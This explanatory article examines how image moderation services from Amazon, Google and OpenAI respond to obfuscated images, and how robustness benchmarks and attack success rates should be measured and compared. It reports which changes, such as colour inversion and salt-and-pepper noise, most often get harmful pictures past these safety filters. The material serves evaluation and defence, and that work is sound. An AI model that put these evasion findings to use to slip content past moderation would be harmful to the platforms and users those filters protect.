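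The gap between Google and OpenAI on inverted pictures is small enough to be due to chance. It grows if we also count the pictures that each service had already missed before they were inverted. Google's service would then miss 77 of the 1,000 inverted pictures and OpenAI's would miss 162, assuming that neither service flagged an inverted picture after missing the original.

Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing older classifiers with services built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o) doesn't by itself make moderation reliable. The results support this for OpenAI's service, which is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. Amazon and Google don't disclose enough about their models to tell whether the conclusion applies to them. The researchers didn't test any older classifiers, so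 the newer services could still be an improvement.

OpenAI's model is not especially new either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes the September 2024 version. A service built on a more recent model might do better.

### Differences between kinds of content

All three fixed changes affected OpenAI's decisions about UnsafeBench and the memes much more than its decisions about pornography. One possible reason is that the pornographic pictures are clear cases with high scores, while more of the others score near the cut-off, where a small drop can change the decision. The published rates don't show how close each picture's score was to the cut-off.

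The memes come from Hateful Memes, a collection in which the harm often depends on a picture and its caption together. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, lists hate and harassment as text-only categories. Both automatically score zero when a developer sends a picture alone, as Alecci and colleagues did. They nevertheless take the results as evidence that simple changes affect the combined meaning of picture and caption.

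The service must therefore have flagged the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content. The 21.47% for colour inversion measures how often it dropped those flags, not whether it can recognise a hateful meme. For the same reason, the 10,268 memes it passed aren't evidence of failure. Alecci and colleagues kept the memes, although they had excluded the unsupported categories from UnsafeBench to avoid this problem.

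In UnsafeBench, self-harm pictures had the highest attack success rate, averaged over all the changes, followed by sexual pictures. Violent pictures had the lowest rate at most of the strengths tested. The self-harm result may rest on few pictures, because Qu and colleagues labelled only 185 of the 994 pictures in that category unsafe, and Alecci and colleagues don't report how many of them the service flagged.

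### Structural similarity as a limit

When Alecci and colleagues tried every strength of noise and blur, noise changed OpenAI's decision at least once for more than 99% of the flagged pornographic pictures, and blur did so for 86% to 89%. These figures don't show how many of the altered pictures were still recognisable. Strong noise or blur can make a picture unrecognisable, and a service that passes such a picture hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

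For their main comparison, the researchers therefore set a minimum similarity between the altered picture and the original, and used the most heavily altered version of each picture that stayed above it. They measured similarity with multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. At a minimum of 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise changed 45.53% of Amazon's decisions, 31.68% of Google's and 30.37% of OpenAI's. Lowering the minimum raised the rates.

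The basic version of the score, SSIM, compares small matching patches of two pictures. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average brightness of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances of their brightness, and σ₁₂ the covariance, which is positive if the patches tend to get lighter and darker in the same places. Then

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The score for the whole picture is the average over all patches. MS-SSIM also compares contrast and pattern in several smaller, smoother copies of the pictures.

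The formula does not depend on what the picture shows. A colour negative, for instance, swaps light and dark areas, so σ₁₂ is about −σ₁² and the second factor is close to −1 wherever there is much contrast. The negative therefore gets a very low score, although people can usually still recognise it. Its MS-SSIM score may not even be valid, because the calculation raises such negative values to fractional powers (*Understanding SSIM*, 2020).

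But a greyscale copy can score a perfect 1, because software often converts both pictures to grey before comparing them. Alecci and colleagues applied the limit only to blur and noise, so neither problem directly affects their results. Still, the two examples show that similarity is not the same as recognisability.

*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2023) compared SSIM with human judgement on images produced by attacks that reconstruct a model's training pictures. Five people were asked whether they could recognise each reconstruction. The researchers ranked 14 models by how recognisable the reconstructions were, once according to people and once according to SSIM. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was only 0.29, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 65% of the pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance.

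This evidence is indirect, because reconstructions don't look like blurred or noisy photographs and the study used the basic SSIM. Still, it gives little reason to think that people stop recognising pictures below a minimum of 0.6. The same minimum may also allow unrecognisable pictures for one kind of change and exclude recognisable ones for another. Alecci and colleagues report no recognition test with people, so some of the successes at 0.6 may be pictures that a human moderator couldn't judge either.

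### Layered checks, regular tests and human review

Alecci and colleagues recommend that platforms use these services as one layer among several, combine different signals, test their systems regularly with realistic changes, and send uncertain or high-risk pictures for further automated or human review. OpenAI similarly tells developers to treat its scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block, and AWS warns that its service isn't an exhaustive filter.

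Adding a second or third service helps less if the services miss the same pictures, and Alecci and colleagues don't report how much the misses overlap. Of the pornographic pictures that all three services flagged before inversion, about 0.2% would get past all three after inversion if the misses were independent, and around 6% if they overlapped as much as possible. Blocking a picture whenever any one service flags it would also cause more false alarms, which the study doesn't measure.

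Regular testing matters partly because the services change. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its model and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Amazon's service reports its model version, so a platform can repeat its tests after each update. The tests should include harmless pictures with the same alterations, to measure false alarms.

Platforms can't rely on the companies' published figures instead. The accuracy figures in OpenAI's June 2026 document cover only text. In the Reuters report *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, Vyas and Davis (2026) tested a new tool that Meta said could identify pictures from its own AI generator even after cropping. The tool verified all 40 test pictures when they were whole but failed on 55% after cropping. It looks for an invisible watermark, so the test concerned where a picture came from,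 not what it showed.

Human review works only if the right pictures reach the reviewers. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Rekognition* describes an add-on that can select pictures for review either by the confidence scores of their labels or at random. (Amazon closed the add-on to new customers on 30 July 2026.) If an obfuscation removes every label, the picture has no confidence score to trigger a review.

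Random selection can still find such a picture, but will rarely do so if obfuscated images are as uncommon as in Yuan and colleagues' 2018 collection. A random sample is therefore better for estimating how many obfuscated pictures get through than for stopping them.

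## How to compare results across types of obfuscation

If a model recognises 60% of pictures under one obfuscation and 80% under another, the first isn't necessarily more dangerous. It may be so strong that people can't recognise many of the pictures either. The pictures that matter to a platform are the ones that people recognise and the model misses. If people recognise a share h of all pictures and the model recognises a share a, the share that only people recognise is at least h − a and at most the smaller of h and 1 − a.

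Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of the pictures under a harder obfuscation and 20% under an easier one, while people recognise 65% and 99% respectively. The pictures that people recognise but the model misclassifies then make up 5% to 40% of the total for the harder obfuscation and 19% to 20% for the easier one. The accuracy figures alone don't determine which obfuscation is more dangerous, because that depends on how often people and the model fail on the same pictures.

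### How each benchmark sets the strength

The makers of each benchmark had their own rule for how strong an obfuscation should be, so a low score can have different causes.

| Benchmark | Rule for the strength | What else may lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Stimberg and colleagues | The most damaging settings for one Big Transfer model that leave at most 2 of 50 pictures unrecognisable | Weaknesses shared with Big Transfer |
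| LAION-C | Five levels, from nearly perfect accuracy down to chance | The spacing of the levels |
| Alecci and colleagues (blur and noise) | The strongest version that stays above a minimum MS-SSIM | Damage that MS-SSIM underrates |
| SmuggleBench | At least two of three annotators can read the text | Text that the third annotator couldn't read |

LAION-C shows how much the rule can matter. If accuracy fell in equal steps from 100% to chance, it would average 53% over the five levels for any distortion. Which of two distortions is harder can also depend on which levels a benchmark includes. The vision transformer that Li and colleagues later fine-tuned averaged 80% accuracy on the two mildest levels of Mosaic and 75% on the two mildest levels of Vertical Lines. On the three strongest levels, it averaged 22% on Mosaic and 35% on Vertical Lines.

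Papers on recent corruption benchmarks warn against comparing different corruptions at the same severity level. In *CrowdCC* (2026), which tests models that count people in crowds, the levels order intensity within each corruption but don't equate difficulty across corruptions. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tried to match the levels using similarity scores on 500 images per dataset, but the new corruptions were often still harsher than the established ones at the top level. *AegisBench* (2026), which covers aerial search and rescue, adds that its levels weren't fitted to real incidents, so a level doesn't indicate how bad conditions get in practice.

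Similarity scores don't even agree with each other. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) gives three of them for each level of many kinds of damage. For one camera fault, a wrongly set black level, PSNR rates level 2 as slightly milder than level 1, while LPIPS rates it as clearly stronger. (PSNR compares pixel values, and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures.)

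Another approach is to divide a model's accuracy on a distortion by the accuracy of a model trained directly on it, as the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA does. On LAION-C, this nearly removes the difference between Mosaic and Vertical Lines. The vision transformer's accuracy before fine-tuning was 56% of its accuracy afterwards on Mosaic and 55% on Vertical Lines. But a trained model may use cues that people can't see, so the ratio measures how much training could improve a model, not how much people can recognise. The choice of strengths also still matters, because, as Kang and colleagues warn, including too many or too few from one part of the range can make a distortion look artificially strong or weak.

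### How the three hold-outs affect the headline score

Stimberg and colleagues found that the set of three held-out obfuscations is among the hardest of the 1,540 possible sets of three for every model family except CLIP.

This was likely from the start because a model can't score higher on a set than on the hardest obfuscation in it, and two of the hold-outs are the hardest obfuscations for whole families of models. Each obfuscation also belongs to 210 of the 1,540 sets, so one very hard obfuscation lowers the score on about a seventh of them.

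The headline score is therefore a cautious estimate for most models. ViT-B8, which scored 61.9%, would probably do better against three obfuscations picked at random. CLIP's 55.5% is likely closer to its typical result, so the 6-point gap probably understates ViT-B8's usual lead.

The choice may also favour designs that didn't exist in 2023. The researchers chose obfuscations that were hard for the model families they had, and a new design with different weaknesses may score higher on them without being more robust overall. Later researchers could check this by reporting the median over all 1,540 sets next to the headline score. The published dataset includes everything needed to calculate the median, although it would mean little for a model trained on some of the obfuscations.

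### How high a score could be

ViT-B8 scores 61.9%, and some of the 38 points it misses are for pictures that nobody can recognise. Suppose that 2 of every 50 pictures, or 4%, are unrecognisable under each of the three hold-outs. The share that is unrecognisable under at least one hold-out would then be between 4%, if they are the same pictures each time, and 12%, if they are always different. A model that recognised everything people can would score between 88% and 96%.

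The samples of 50 make this range less certain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a general warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. The three samples had 6 failures in 150, which is consistent with an average failure rate of about 1.5% to 8.5%. At those rates, between 1.5% and about 25% of pictures would fail under at least one hold-out, which puts the ceiling between 75% and 98%.

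The procedure may also have accepted settings that were too strong, because the researchers stopped at the first settings that passed. Settings that make 8% of pictures unrecognisable would pass the check about 23% of the time. But two failures was the maximum allowed, and some samples may have had fewer.

Stimberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling in a different way, by combining models.

| Combination | Worst-case accuracy |
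|---|---|
| CLIP for PerspectiveComposition, ViT-B8 for the other two hold-outs | 69.82% |
| ViT-B8 or CLIP is right | 80.36% |
| At least one of the best models from the five groups is right | 86.89% |
| At least one of all 38 models is right | 95.12% |

Only the combination in the top row is a classifier someone could build. The others count a picture as correct if any model gets it right, and in practice nobody would know which model was right. They are still useful for estimating how many pictures contain enough information to be recognised, because a picture that some good model recognises probably does.

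With 38 models, however, luck plays too large a part. If 38 programs each picked one of the 16 categories at random, at least one would be right about 91% of the time, and for 76% of photographs, each of the three versions would have at least one right answer. With five programs, that 76% would fall to 2%. Real models don't guess at random, and their errors overlap, but the researchers also call the 95.12% too extreme, since adding enough random models would bring the figure arbitrarily close to 100%.

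The paper concludes that scores above 80% are realistic. By the estimates of 80.36% and 86.89%, ViT-B8 has 18 to 25 points left to gain, rather than the 38 that separate it from 100%. Neither estimate is a strict limit, because a model may detect traces of an object that people can't see.

*SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods that change how a model represents images internally, leaves out ImageNet-C's strongest level of corruption because the damage there often hides the object. This removes most of the unreadable images, but also any readable ones that a filter should catch.

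### What the percentage is a percentage of

Moderation studies use different denominators for attack success rates. For example, suppose two hypothetical services check the same 100 harmful pictures. Service A flags 80 before obfuscation. Afterwards, it flags 60 of those 80 and 5 that it had missed. Service B flags 50 before obfuscation and 45 of those 50 afterwards.

| Measure | Service A | Service B |
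|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all pictures | 35 of 100 = 35% | 55 of 100 = 55% |
| Success rate over pictures it flagged when clean | 20 of 80 = 25% | 5 of 50 = 10% |
| Accuracy on the obfuscated pictures | 65% | 45% |

Service B looks more robust than service A if we count only the pictures each service flagged when clean, but it lets through 20 more harmful pictures. Both success rates are correct. The rate over flagged pictures measures how much damage the obfuscation does, and the rate over all pictures measures how much harmful material gets through.

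This choice can also change how real services rank. With salt-and-pepper noise and a minimum similarity of 0.6, Alecci and colleagues report success rates of 30.37% against OpenAI's service and 31.68% against Google's. OpenAI's service had already missed 88 of the 1,000 clean pictures, and Google's had missed only 15. If the noise never caused a service to flag a picture it had missed when clean, OpenAI's would miss 36.5% of all the noisy pictures and Google's 32.7%. Amazon's would do worst by either measure, at 45.5% or 47.6%.

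SmuggleBench's denominator is all images, so GPT-5's 98.6% isn't comparable with any of the rates Alecci and colleagues report. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same problem in tests that try to make AI systems break their safety rules. They argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" of attack success rates.

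### Average, worst case or a table by type

An average over types makes sense when the tester knows roughly how often each type occurs and the people who make the pictures won't adapt to the filter. The expected accuracy is then the average of the model's accuracy on each type, weighted by that type's share of the obfuscated pictures. A plain average gives every type the same weight, but types are seldom equally common on a platform.

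A worst-case score suits an adversary who can choose among types of obfuscation. There are two versions. One takes the model's lowest accuracy on any single type, which fits an adversary who finds the type the filter handles worst and uses it for every picture. The other, which Stimberg and colleagues use, counts a picture as correct only if the model is right about it under every type. This fits an adversary who tries several obfuscations on each picture until one works.

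Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, found that the models that do best on average can differ from those that do best in the worst case. They tested 16 defended models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. They used nine types of attack, most of them subtle, at 20 strengths each. They divided each accuracy by that of a model trained directly on the attack, then scored each model by its average and by its lowest result. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on average.

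The worst-case scores hardly separate the models. The top three are 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, and all 16 models did worse than random guessing under their worst attack. These scores show that no model is safe, but they're a poor basis for choosing among them. A single type of obfuscation can also dominate the worst-case score. In one experiment, longer training generally raised the average score and lowered the worst-case score. Dai and colleagues traced the drop to elastic attacks, which warp the picture, and found that the worst case improved for every other type.

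A table of results by obfuscation type makes such causes visible and helps readers who know which obfuscations to expect. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of models that use readings from physical sensors, reports that the best model under one kind of sensor failure may be among the worst under another, and recommends separate results for people who know how their sensors tend to fail. Among image classifiers, the largest ConvNeXt model beats ViT-B8 on 8 of the 22 obfuscations, despite its lower headline score.

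Models with similar averages can differ in which obfuscations they handle well. The two best models on LAION-C, both from the EVA family, average 67.5% and 66.8%. The first does better on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers, and the second does better on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. Without Stickers, their averages would be 70.3% and 72.0%, and the second would rank higher.

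Readers can't calculate the worst case for each picture from a table of results by obfuscation type, because it depends on whether different types cause failures on the same pictures. If researchers publish the results for every picture, others can calculate whichever summary they need.

### What belongs beside the score

Each robustness score should appear alongside the model's clean accuracy, because a better classifier usually does better on obfuscated images too. Stimberg and colleagues found a clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and worst-case accuracy on the hold-out obfuscations. A high score may therefore reflect general ability rather than special resistance to obfuscation. The drop from clean accuracy isn't enough on its own either, because a model with low clean accuracy can only drop by a small amount.

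False alarms matter because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Fine-tuning on SmuggleBench made one model miss far less but raised its false alarms about fivefold. An obfuscation can also push a model towards one answer. A ResNet-50 called many pictures "clock" under PerspectiveTransform, perhaps because a tilted photograph on a black background looks like a clock on a wall. Under Texturize, it called many pictures "elephant", probably because some of the textures are grey like elephant skin. If elephants were prohibited, Texturize would seem harmless, because the model's bias towards "elephant" would make it flag many elephants, along with many other animals.

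A comparison of training methods also needs several training runs with different random seeds. LAION-C has enough pictures to make a 3-point difference between two models statistically significant, but this accounts only for chance in selecting the pictures, and training the same model again could also change its score. When two equally good models are compared on 22 obfuscations, a test with the usual 5% error rate would produce about one "significant" difference by chance.

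Human scores depend on the viewing conditions. In the LAION-C experiment, the students had little time and saw small pictures, less than 6 cm wide at a distance of 65 cm. Larger pictures would probably have helped with small visible fragments, though smaller ones may help with words hidden in the layout of a scene. A claim that people can or can't recognise an obfuscated picture should therefore include the picture's size, the time limit, and whether people knew what to look for.

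### Reading the results of two invented filters

Suppose a platform tests two filters, P and Q, on 100 prohibited pictures, each in three obfuscated versions. The table shows how many pictures each filter catches.

| | Filter P | Filter Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 97 | 88 |
| Overlay | 95 | 78 |
| Recolouring | 90 | 76 |
| Warping | 55 | 74 |
| Average of the three obfuscations | 80 | 76 |
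| Lowest of the three | 55 | 74 |
| Caught in all three versions | 55 | 40 |
| False alarms on harmless pictures | 2% | 6% |

P has the better average only if the three obfuscations are about equally common. Q catches more if warping makes up more than about 45% of obfuscated posts and the rest are split equally between overlays and recolouring.

If an attacker knows that warping works best on P and always uses it, Q is clearly better, because it lets through 26 pictures and P lets through 45. If the attacker instead tries all three obfuscations on every picture, P is better, because its failures all fall on the same 45 pictures, while Q's are spread over 60.

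The platform then shows people the 100 warped pictures, and they recognise only 60. If those 60 include all 55 that P catches, P misses only 5 recognisable pictures. Q misses 26 warped pictures, and people may recognise all of them. The platform would have to check which pictures Q misses before choosing it for its resistance to warping. It would also need enough moderators, because Q would raise 60,000 false alarms on a million harmless pictures, compared with 20,000 for P.
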